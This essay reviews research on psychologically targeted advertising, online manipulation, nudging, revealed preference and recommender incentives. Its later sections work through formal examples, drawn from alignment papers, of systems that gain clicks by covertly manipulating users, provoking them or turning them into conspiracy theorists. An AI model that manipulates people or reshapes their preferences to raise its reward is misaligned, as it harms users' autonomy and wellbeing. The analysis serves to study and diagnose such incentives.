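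Facebook let advertisers select people by what they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues had a database that linked millions of users' likes to their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They picked the likes whose users had the most extreme average scores. For example, liking the television series *Stargate* was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

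In the first experiment, they advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, using some advertisements designed for extraverts and others for introverts. Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The matched groups made only 238 purchases and the mismatched groups 152, a difference of about one purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

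The clicks figure comes from the second experiment, which promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people and matched the advertisements to their openness to experience, which covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. Matching made people 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. The effect on installations came mainly from people low in openness. In the third experiment, Matz and colleagues rewrote an advertisement for a puzzle game whose audience was mostly introverted. The company's usual text promised "intense action", while the new text suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The new text drew about 30% more clicks and 15% more installations.

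Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argued that these designs cannot support causal conclusions. The problem is that Facebook's software decides which members of an audience see each advertisement, and it looks for the people most likely to respond. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain how this can even reverse the result of a comparison. Here is an invented example:

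| | Response to advertisement A | Response to advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 3% | 2% |
| Other users | 1% | 0.5% |

Ad A works better than ad B with both keen users and other users. But suppose the platform shows A to an audience with 20% keen users, and B to one with 80%. The overall response rate is then 1.4% for A and 1.7% for B, so B appears to be better. The advertiser sees only the totals and cannot correct for the difference in audiences.

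Matz and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but considered it unlikely that they explain this pattern of results. The design of the first two experiments offers some protection, because neither a better advertisement nor an audience keener to buy would by itself produce an advantage for matching. But the design cannot rule out that Facebook found likelier buyers within each audience for the matched advertisement. Other critics, Sharp and colleagues, thought that the findings counted against psychological targeting, which Matz and colleagues disputed in *Reply to Sharp et al*.

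The first two experiments compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, so part of the difference may come from mismatched advertisements putting people off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, gives some reason to suspect this. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals did better than generic ones in only one.

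Most later evidence suggests that personality targeting has little effect. *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026) combined 41 studies and found that online traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour. After controlling for flaws in design and evaluation, it found that the whole procedure, from predicting personality to tailoring the message, had almost no effect.

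More positive results tend to come from experiments outside live advertising systems. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages written by ChatGPT had more influence than generic ones. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. Tailoring them to age and gender did not significantly raise engagement, and people's stated preferences in surveys did not reliably predict which version would do well. This test has the same weakness as the 2017 experiments, because Meta's software chose who saw which advertisement. It also did not tailor the advertisements to personality.

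The 2017 experiments are weak evidence that a machine can infer someone's character from a few likes and use it to control her. But Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) reviewed 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements of all kinds generally work better than generic ones. A recommender also doesn't need a personality score, because it can learn directly from what each user clicks.

### Persuasion and manipulation

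Burr and colleagues count it as "persuasion" when a system exploits a user's weaknesses without deceiving or coercing her. Other authors would call this manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion, in their narrower sense, means giving her reasons that she can consider. A coerced person knows that she has no acceptable alternative, whereas a manipulated person thinks that the decision was entirely her own.

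Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger proposed a more detailed account in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They consider four criteria: whether the system has an incentive to change a person, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it harms the person. Their definition uses the first three, so a system manipulates if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone.

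Burr and colleagues describe how some app developers monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before a player loses interest and quits, probably so that she will encounter more of the features that cost money. The company has an incentive to keep her playing, and it changes the game because she is about to stop. She notices only that the game has become more fun. By the 2023 definition, the game has manipulated her, even if she has a pleasant evening, spends nothing and is not harmed. Leaving harm out of the definition seems right, because people can object to having been manipulated for their own good.

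Covertness is harder to define. It more plausibly depends on how the influence works on the user than on whether she knows why the site made a recommendation. Hardly anyone knows why a video site recommended a particular documentary, so if ignorance were enough, nearly every recommendation would be manipulative. If a user would still choose the documentary after learning how the site picked it, her ignorance did not matter much.

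*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) complicates this. In the experiment, people saw political advertisements, some tailored to their personality, with or without a pop-up warning about targeting. The tailored advertisements remained more persuasive despite the warning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that the pop-up discloses the targeting but not how the wording affects the reader, so part of the influence is still hidden. That is a fair reply, but it means that labelling an advertisement as targeted doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. The result also suggests that exploiting a weakness may be objectionable even when the person knows about it.

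### Manipulation without intentions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as intentional, which seems to exclude recommenders, because a ranker that multiplies probabilities by weights does not intend anything in the ordinary sense. The 2023 definition includes the words "as if" to avoid this problem, so a system only has to behave as though it had the intention.

One can test whether a recommender shows posts in order to produce an effect by asking whether it would keep showing them if the effect disappeared. Suppose misleading headlines stopped attracting extra clicks. A recommender that learns from clicks would soon stop favouring them, so their effect on clicks explains why it showed them. This does not establish that the recommender was also trying to change anyone's opinions. One would have to find that it stopped showing certain posts when they no longer changed opinions,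 even though they attracted as many clicks as before.

Biologists describe deception without intention. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and males carry pollen between flowers as they try to mate with them. The resemblance evolved because plants that had it left more offspring, without the orchid having any concept of a bee. Selection by clicks can produce something similar, a system that exploits a user's weakness without representing it as a weakness. Burr and colleagues point out that a system learning in this way cannot determine whether it has discovered what a user wants or where she is vulnerable.

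The company that owns a recommender can be blamed for manipulation, even if some people will feel that the word doesn't fit the system itself because it implies blame. If the company discovers that its system keeps people watching by exploiting their inability to stop, and leaves it running because this is profitable, then the company intends the manipulation in the ordinary sense. Before the discovery, it seems reasonable to say that the system had a manipulative effect and to ask whether the company should have checked.

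### Autonomy and the ethics of nudging

Autonomy is the ability to direct one's own behaviour. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. On procedural accounts such as Harry Frankfurt's, it depends on how a person comes to act, particularly whether she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. Relational accounts also require that her material and social surroundings give her genuine opportunities. A feed that never shows her a certain kind of job may reduce her autonomy in the relational sense, however carefully she considers the jobs it does show.

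Nudges are a problem mainly for the procedural accounts, because many nudges work before the person has reflected on anything. Burr and colleagues report Sunstein's defence that this is not true of all nudges. Some make sure that people know what they are choosing, some help people who want to make a choice, and others help people who would rather not. He adds that arguments about "autonomy" in the abstract cause confusion, and that one should look at particular practices. Every page has to present its options somehow, so he has a point that objecting to nudges in general achieves little.

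To judge particular cases, Burr and colleagues ask separately whether a nudge raises or lowers the user's autonomy and whether it raises or lowers her utility. This gives four combinations:

| | User utility rises | User utility falls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rises | A film site reminds her that her free trial ends tomorrow, and she cancels a subscription she does not want | A site encourages her to browse the full catalogue, and she picks a worse film than the one it would have recommended |
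| Autonomy falls | A preselected privacy setting protects her, although she never thinks about it | Autoplay keeps her watching until two in the morning, and she regrets it |

Autoplay is a better example of the worst combination than the coercive or deceptive nudge that Burr and colleagues give, because by their definitions a nudge cannot be either. Autoplay is a nudge that can be bad for someone on both counts even though it involves no lies and removes no options.

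The privacy setting is a harder case. Burr and colleagues note that defaults leave the user out of the decision and assume that she wants the outcome. If she does, she may well be happy to be spared the effort. But she has learned nothing, and she is just as dependent on the next default, which may not suit her. Till Grüne-Yanoff and Ralph Hertwig distinguish defaults from "boosts" for this reason, since boosts teach people something that helps them decide for themselves.

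Nudges that prompt reflection, which Neil Levy calls "nudges to reason", seem to avoid the difficulty. Burr and colleagues imagine interrupting a user who is about to share an emotional news story to ask whether she trusts it enough to endorse it. This interferes with a reflex but leaves the decision to her.

Geoff Keeling has objected that even these nudges fail to respect people's autonomy, because they do not treat people as capable of rational deliberation. The objection comes from Kantian ethics, which requires us to treat one another as rational agents. On this view, designers should influence the user by giving her a reason, such as evidence that the story is false, and letting her judge it, rather than manage her with a prompt because they expect her not to think.

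This objection seems too strict when applied to the prompt itself. A friend who asks "are you sure?" before someone sends an angry email is not usually being disrespectful, and the question makes sense only if the sender can think about the answer. The objection is stronger against a system that chooses whom to prompt, and when, based on how they are likely to react. Burr and colleagues warn that a system that profiles individuals may learn how susceptible each is to particular nudges. A shop could then preselect the expensive option only for customers who never change the default, and show everyone else a neutral list. Sunstein's defence does little to justify this, since it depends on nudges that inform people or spare them an unwanted choice, and the shop chose this one because it works on those customers.

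## What a click shows about what a user wants

If a shop preselects the expensive option for customers who never change a default, its records will show that those customers chose it. To conclude that they preferred it, the shop must also assume that people's choices reveal what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference, and Burr and colleagues trace it to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. Under this assumption, someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price prefers tea. Given enough consistent choices, an economist can construct a utility function for her without asking her anything.

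Recommenders mostly rely on the same assumption. The usual way of evaluating them treats what users do as the ground truth about whether they are satisfied, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026). One reason is that platforms have much more data on behaviour than answers from users about their satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of them. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas every view produces a viewing time.

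Burr and colleagues add that a company may not need to know whether past behaviour reveals anyone's true intentions, as long as it predicts future behaviour. They are right about prediction, but predicting what people do is not enough to support the claim that a feed gives them what they want.

### One video, six explanations

The economist Amartya Sen objected to revealed preference in the 1970s. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) recounts his argument that someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward he feels he has earned or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought that telling the two apart requires introspection and discussion as well as observation.

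Brown considers a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught her eye although she has no preference between the two. She may think it a waste of time and wish she had watched the first one, or wish for something different from both. She may have watched it because she hated it. Or she may not have been watching at all, because her husband had started talking to her. A system that learns from viewing time will show her more videos like the second in all six cases. Brown adds that stopping for a few seconds is barely a decision, so it is odd to treat it as a considered choice.

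More data would settle some of these cases. The interrupted user will probably not stop at the next video of that kind, and the one who enjoyed it may search for others. The difficult case is a user who watches such videos to the end every time and wishes she didn't. Burr and colleagues suggest that this may be common, and that recommenders are "not learning what users really want, but rather what they cannot resist".

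In data from Time Well Spent, a campaign about technology and attention, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use, people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% regretted their use of it. The 64% figure is hard to interpret because someone who regrets the last twenty minutes of an hour may have been glad of the first forty.

### BBC readers and tabloid headlines

The other evidence comes from an early study of news clicks, *What Makes Us Click?* (Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, 2012), which modelled the readers of six news outlets, including the BBC. Each outlet published a list of top stories chosen by its editors and a list of its most-clicked stories. The researchers paired top stories that had also made the most-clicked list with top stories from the same day that had not. For the BBC, on average, they trained each model on about 85,000 pairs and tested it on 16,000.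 The models used only the words in each story's title and short description to predict which story in a pair had attracted more clicks. Their accuracy rarely fell below 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Hensinger and colleagues then used the models to score a year of top stories from 33 outlets. The model of BBC readers ranked the stories of three tabloids as the most appealing, with the *Daily Mirror* first, the *Daily Mail* second and the *Sun* third, and ranked the BBC's stories 25th.

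Burr and colleagues ask why these readers don't just read the tabloids. The 2012 paper, which Cristianini also co-wrote, states that it studied what makes people click on an article, not what makes them choose an outlet. The BBC's most-clicked stories scored about as high as the *Mirror*'s top stories, so its readers were apparently choosing the BBC stories worded most like a tabloid's. Someone can sensibly want a reliable news site and then start with its liveliest story. Nobody asked the readers what they wanted, so the study cannot show whether they clicked out of weakness or taste. Revealed preference is ambiguous here because readers choose both a site and an article, and a recommender that learns only from the choice of article will make the site more like a tabloid.

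### Two selves with one thumb

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turned the idea of content that people cannot resist into a mathematical model. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right thing to do.

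The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. She watches a series of videos, and four quantities describe what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of a video to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- $q$ is the probability, after each video, that her reflective self wants another.
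- $p$ is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, she gains $v-W$ from each. Then her reflective self has had enough, but she keeps watching for as long as her impulsive self is hooked. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each of them costs her $W$. Adding the phases together gives

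$$\text{utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected utility of the whole visit is positive.

Suppose that $v=3$ and $W=1$. The table compares an initial feed with four possible changes to it.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos she wanted | Videos she didn't | Engagement | Utility |
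|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial feed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Hardest | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two changes both raise engagement from 6 videos to 9. One raises her utility by 6 and the other lowers it by 3, but a company that measures only engagement would consider them equally good. The next change looks best by that measure but leaves her with almost no utility. With the last feed, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops using the app. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

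More data on visit lengths doesn't help, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. With $q=0.75$ and $p=0.5$, she watches five videos on average, wants four of them and gains 7. With $q=0.5$ and $p=0.75$, she still watches five on average, but wants only two and gains 1.

The news site in the earlier example put a misleading article first because its reward did not include the value of reading it. In this model, the company cares about that value because it is trying to make users happy, but it misreads the evidence. Good intentions alone would therefore not fix the problem.

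The prediction that she leaves depends on an optimistic assumption, that she can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to her. Someone who underestimates her impulsive self would keep opening the app at a loss. The model also treats all videos as similar and leaves out habits that build up over time. (A later model, in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), gives the reflective self more to do, by asking how far ahead she must look to steer the system.)

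### When engagement is a good guide

If users have no impulsive self ($p=0$) and all content is equally valuable, longer visits mean happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and utility can favour different content for only two reasons. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the content that is best for the user, or it holds her interest for longer but is worth less per item. The second can happen even when the user has full self-control, for example if she watches a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

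If neither problem is large, maximising engagement does little harm. Suppose $p$ is never above 0.1, the average value of the content is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed would lead the user to watch five videos per visit, with each visit worth about 10 to her. By their theorem, she would lose at most about 1.3 of that value if the company maximised engagement instead.

Moreishness can also be good for the user. A good cliffhanger makes a series both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Suppose $q=0.8$ and the value of a video rises with moreishness, from 3 when $p=0$ towards 4 as $p$ approaches 1. The user's utility then increases until $p$ is about 0.55, so engagement is a good guide to her utility up to that point. But engagement continues to rise until $p$ is about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 videos per visit and gains nothing.

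Whether engagement shows what users want depends on a company's content, and the company cannot find out from engagement alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking some users how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with the length of their visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

### Errors that have nothing to do with temptation

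Clicks can also be noisy, as when a user taps the wrong item or gets up to answer the door. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, explains why these errors may not cancel out, even for a recommender designed only to satisfy users. If 20% of users prefer documentaries and 80% prefer comedies, a system with a noisy signal of each user's preference does better to guess comedy when the signal is unclear, because more people prefer it.

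If the errors follow the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the groups' average signals, comedy fans get comedies about 97% of the time, but documentary fans get documentaries only about 19% of the time. Other kinds of noise can have the opposite effect. If documentary fans send much clearer signals than comedy fans, documentaries can make up as much as 40% of recommendations, twice the share of users who prefer them.

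### What people report about their feeds

The direct way to test revealed preference is to ask people about what their feeds show them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel.

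People rated tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the feed made people feel somewhat angrier but also slightly happier.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to stated preferences. That seems right about politics but too strong about the feed as a whole. They compared the ranking with accounts people had chosen to follow, which is a demanding standard, and it still did a little better. But Twitter's internal tests had found that people also spent more time on the site because of the ranking, and a gain of 0.06 suggests that little of that extra time went to tweets they valued more. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely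 to be Democrats, and Twitter has since changed its ranking.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. The participants blamed the algorithm, which they thought favoured engagement over the quality they cared about. When they arranged a feed for an imaginary person, it was of higher quality than one built to maximise engagement, and they considered it more satisfying, though it is easier to choose responsibly for someone else. The study deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so it cannot show how common the gap is.

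Kuaishou's figures give more support to treating behaviour as evidence of what users want. Users had engaged more than they usually did with videos they reported being satisfied with, and less with those they reported being dissatisfied with. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaire is valid, but it is equally a sign that engagement tracks satisfaction to some extent. However, the question appears while the video is still playing, after seven seconds or half of its length, so it measures enjoyment at a moment when the user's impulsive self would be enjoying the video too. Someone who reports being satisfied with a video late at night may feel differently about the whole evening the next morning.

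Together, these studies suggest that engagement is a fair guide to whether someone likes a video while watching it, but a worse guide to whether they would choose a feed full of such videos. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) proposes that this is because behaviour on busy platforms disproportionately reflects quick emotional reactions.

### Wanting to want something

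Brown argues in *Recommended Selves* that this gap can prevent people from being themselves. The argument uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is about one's desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Frankfurt's example is an addict who takes the drug while wishing that the craving did not move him. In one sense he does what he wants, but he is a bystander to his own behaviour. Brown adds the case of a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to go to work enough to do so every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

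On this view, people are authentic, in one sense, when they act on the desires they endorse. Recommenders learn mainly from clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which show which desires a person acted on but not whether the person endorses them. Brown concludes that recommenders work against authenticity by design, because they feed whichever desires produce these signals.

Brown's best evidence is an experiment on screen time by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022). They let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody was paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People content with their habits would have had no reason to set limits.

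But the same experiment counts against Brown's further claim that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behaviour. Setting a limit is behaviour, and it revealed a second-order desire rather clearly. Unfollowing an account, deleting an app and tapping "not interested" also reveal such desires. The argument works against a recommender that learns only from quick reactions, but it does not rule out behavioural evidence in general. It shows only that some actions are much more informative than others, and that the informative ones are rare.

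### Stated wishes mislead too

Like clicks, survey answers can misrepresent what people want. Few people respond, and those who do may be unusual. People may say they want serious news because it sounds better. They also misjudge their own habits. Burr and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people often reported using their smartphones far less than they did.

What users say they want is not always more admirable than what they click on. Milli and colleagues used participants' answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Each person's feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets, so this is weak evidence about what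 a full feed would look like, but it does suggest that a preference for one's own side in politics may be considered and not just impulsive.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without argument, that what a user wants on reflection should take priority over what she wants on impulse. Often this is reasonable, as with someone who meant to go to bed. But a person may disapprove of her own desires out of snobbery or shame. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women. Someone in her position who had grown up ashamed of such feelings might have said in a survey that she did not want these recommendations, and her clicks would have been closer to what she later came to endorse.

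Brown can accept this, because authenticity on this account also requires self-understanding, which recommendations can sometimes provide. They can also mislead people about themselves, as in another of Brown's examples. A progressive Muslim woman sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she must behave like a conservative, when she is shown them because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

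Sometimes there may be no settled preference for either a click or a survey to reveal. Burr and colleagues mention research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, according to which people often do not know what they prefer and work it out when they have to choose. Someone who has never thought about whether she wants more foreign news will still answer a survey question about it, or click on a foreign story if one appears in her feed. A differently worded question or a different headline might have led to the opposite result.

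This is a problem for the idea of user utility as well as for its measurement, because "by the user's own standards" assumes that she has standards. It probably affects some questions more than others. Few people want a headline to mislead them, and people who set limits on their phones evidently had a view about how long they wanted to spend on them, so a recommender can get these things wrong. But many people have no firm view about how much foreign news they should see, and the same user might accept several different mixes of topics in a feed, depending on what she had seen first.

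## The incentive to change what users want

If what a user sees affects what she wants later, a recommender can earn more clicks either by finding items that suit her or by changing her so that the available items suit her better. Stuart Russell raised this worry early, in a passage of his 2019 book *Human Compatible* quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Russell argues that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he blames click-maximising algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things.

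A recommender system can get more clicks from a user whose wants are easier to predict. Suppose a user wants politics on half of her visits and sport on the other half, and the system cannot predict which. She clicks on the right kind of item with probability 0.6 and never on the wrong kind, so the system averages 0.3 clicks per item whatever it shows. If she comes to want politics on every visit, the system can average 0.6 by showing only politics, even though she likes politics no more than before. Predictability helps the system only when it leads to more clicks, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no reward.

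*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two more reasons why some users are worth more than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

The forum post accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change people for this reason, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so the gain may be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. Even if the gain exists, ordinary training may not find it.

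### Changing a choice and changing the chooser

A shop that puts headphones at the top of the page may influence what a user buys today without changing what she would choose next month. But if the purchase leads her to start reading amplifier reviews, the shop has changed what she wants, because she would now choose differently from the same list.

The forum post counts only some of these changes as changes in preference. Introducing someone to a new YouTube channel makes her more likely to click on its later videos, but she may have wanted such videos all along and not known where to find them. This is a fair point about the word "preference", but the recommender's reward is the same either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups preferences, beliefs and emotions together as the user's "cognitive state".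 This grouping helps in predicting what a system will do but not in judging it, because it also covers changes that few people would object to, such as hearing about a good channel.

People's tastes also change without a recommender, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out. To say that a system changed someone, one has to compare her with how she would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and Foote's paper compares her with how she would have turned out if the system had done nothing. For a feed, doing nothing could mean showing an empty page, a random selection or the newest posts, and each would give a different answer about how the system changed her.

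### Second-order effects

Burr and colleagues call the lasting, unintended changes that interacting with a system causes in a user "second-order effects". The system may be rewarded only for the user's immediate actions, but the interactions can still change her beliefs or her utilities (what she finds rewarding).

A feed can change users' beliefs because it is a biased sample that people tend to treat as a fair one. If nine of the ten posts a user sees favour a policy, she may conclude that nearly everyone supports it, even though the system picked those posts because she was likely to click on them. Burr and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people judge a claim partly by whether others believe it, and that they may have to accept a statement briefly to understand it.

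Repeated rewards can change a user's utilities. When a user pulls down a feed to refresh it, she sometimes gets a new notification and sometimes gets nothing, and gambling machines offer similarly variable rewards. Burr and colleagues raise the possibility that long exposure leads to behavioural addiction, but in 2018 they found too little evidence to settle the matter.

Both kinds of change can reinforce themselves. For example, a user clicks on political articles, so the system shows her more of them. Her views adapt to what she reads, she begins to click on more extreme articles, and the system then shows her more of those. Burr and colleagues call this positive feedback and contrast it with booking a holiday, where a user who succeeds no longer needs the service.

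Positive feedback can level off. Suppose ten extra political posts a week lead a user to click enough for the system to add five more, which lead it to add 2.5 more, and so on. The total settles at 20 extra posts a week. It would keep growing only if each addition were at least as large as the one before, and it would stop once the feed contained only political posts.

A myopic ranker can start such a loop by showing the item most likely to get a click, with the change in the user as a side effect. The change is a means to reward if the system shows the item because of how it will affect her later choices. As with manipulation, the test is whether the system would still show the item if it had no such effect.

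### When it pays to provoke someone

Suppose a left-wing user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on right-wing ones with probability 0.1. Seeing one right-wing article annoys her, and from then on she clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.6. Seeing more right-wing articles has no further effect. The system gets a reward of 1 per click.

| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks, familiar articles only | Expected clicks, one opposing article first |
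|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 17.5 |

Provoking her loses the system 0.3 clicks immediately and gains it 0.2 on every later recommendation, so it increases total clicks only if the system makes at least three recommendations. The system also has to provoke her early. If it makes three recommendations and waits until the second to provoke her, it gets 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.1 clicks, less than the 1.2 it would get by leaving her alone.

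If the recommendations never end, the answer depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Familiar articles forever are worth $0.4/(1-\gamma)$, and provoking her first is worth $0.1+0.6\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. After multiplying both by $1-\gamma$, provocation is better when

$$0.1(1-\gamma)+0.6\gamma>0.4,$$

which means when $\gamma>0.6$. A myopic system has $\gamma=0$, so it compares 0.1 with 0.4 and never provokes her.

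That protection depends on the click probabilities. If she clicked on opposing articles with probability 0.45, perhaps to argue in the comments, a myopic system would show her one straight away. She would become just as annoyed, but as a side effect, because the system would have shown her the article even if it had no effect on her opinions.

The result also depends on how long the annoyance lasts. If it raised her click probability for only one recommendation, provoking her would lose 0.3 expected clicks and gain 0.2, so it would never increase total clicks at any horizon. If it lasted for two, the system would do slightly better by provoking her every third time, with 1.3 expected clicks per three recommendations instead of 1.2.

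Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a similar example, in which a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Leaving him alone is worth 10 to him per step. The first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. Over two steps the system does better to leave him alone, by 20 to 0, but over three it does better to convert him, by 100 to 30.

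They also prove a more general result for models in which a user can change once and cannot change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will cause the user to change, provided the horizon is long enough. In the example of the annoyed reader, the average is 0.6 after the change and 0.4 without it.

Short horizons are not always safer. A longer horizon creates some incentives to influence users but removes others, because some kinds of influence increase reward only in the short term. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A myopic system shows it anyway, while a long-horizon system can learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

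An incentive to change someone isn't always objectionable. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman on a couch whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy she is glad of it. The rewards are the same as in the conspiracy theorist example, yet many people would approve of the trainer and not of the feed. Something other than the reward has to explain the difference, such as whether she signed up for a trainer.

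### Causal influence diagrams

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a method for finding such incentives in larger systems, using a drawing of what affects what called a causal influence diagram. For a feed, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a square for the system's decision, which is what posts to show.
2. Draw a diamond for its reward, which is clicks.
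3. Draw circles for other relevant variables, such as the user's original opinions, the system's data about them, and her opinions after she has seen the posts.
4. Draw an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An arrow into the square shows what the system knows when it decides.
5. Follow the arrows from the square to the diamond, and note which circles lie on the way.

In the diagram, one path leads directly from posts to clicks, and another passes through the user's later opinions. The diagram therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on her later opinions, meaning the system may be able to raise its reward by changing them. Her original opinions also affect what she clicks on, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the system cannot gain by changing them.

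The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let $U$ be the total reward, $X$ the variable in question, and $o$ what the system knows when it decides. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have taken if the system had chosen $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

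$U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the system actually made.

Suppose the system makes three recommendations to the annoyed reader, and the last two are familiar articles. The best first choice is the opposing article, which brings the total to 1.3 clicks. If the system made the same choice but her opinions were what they would have been after a familiar article, the total would fall to 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9. Because the totals differ, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

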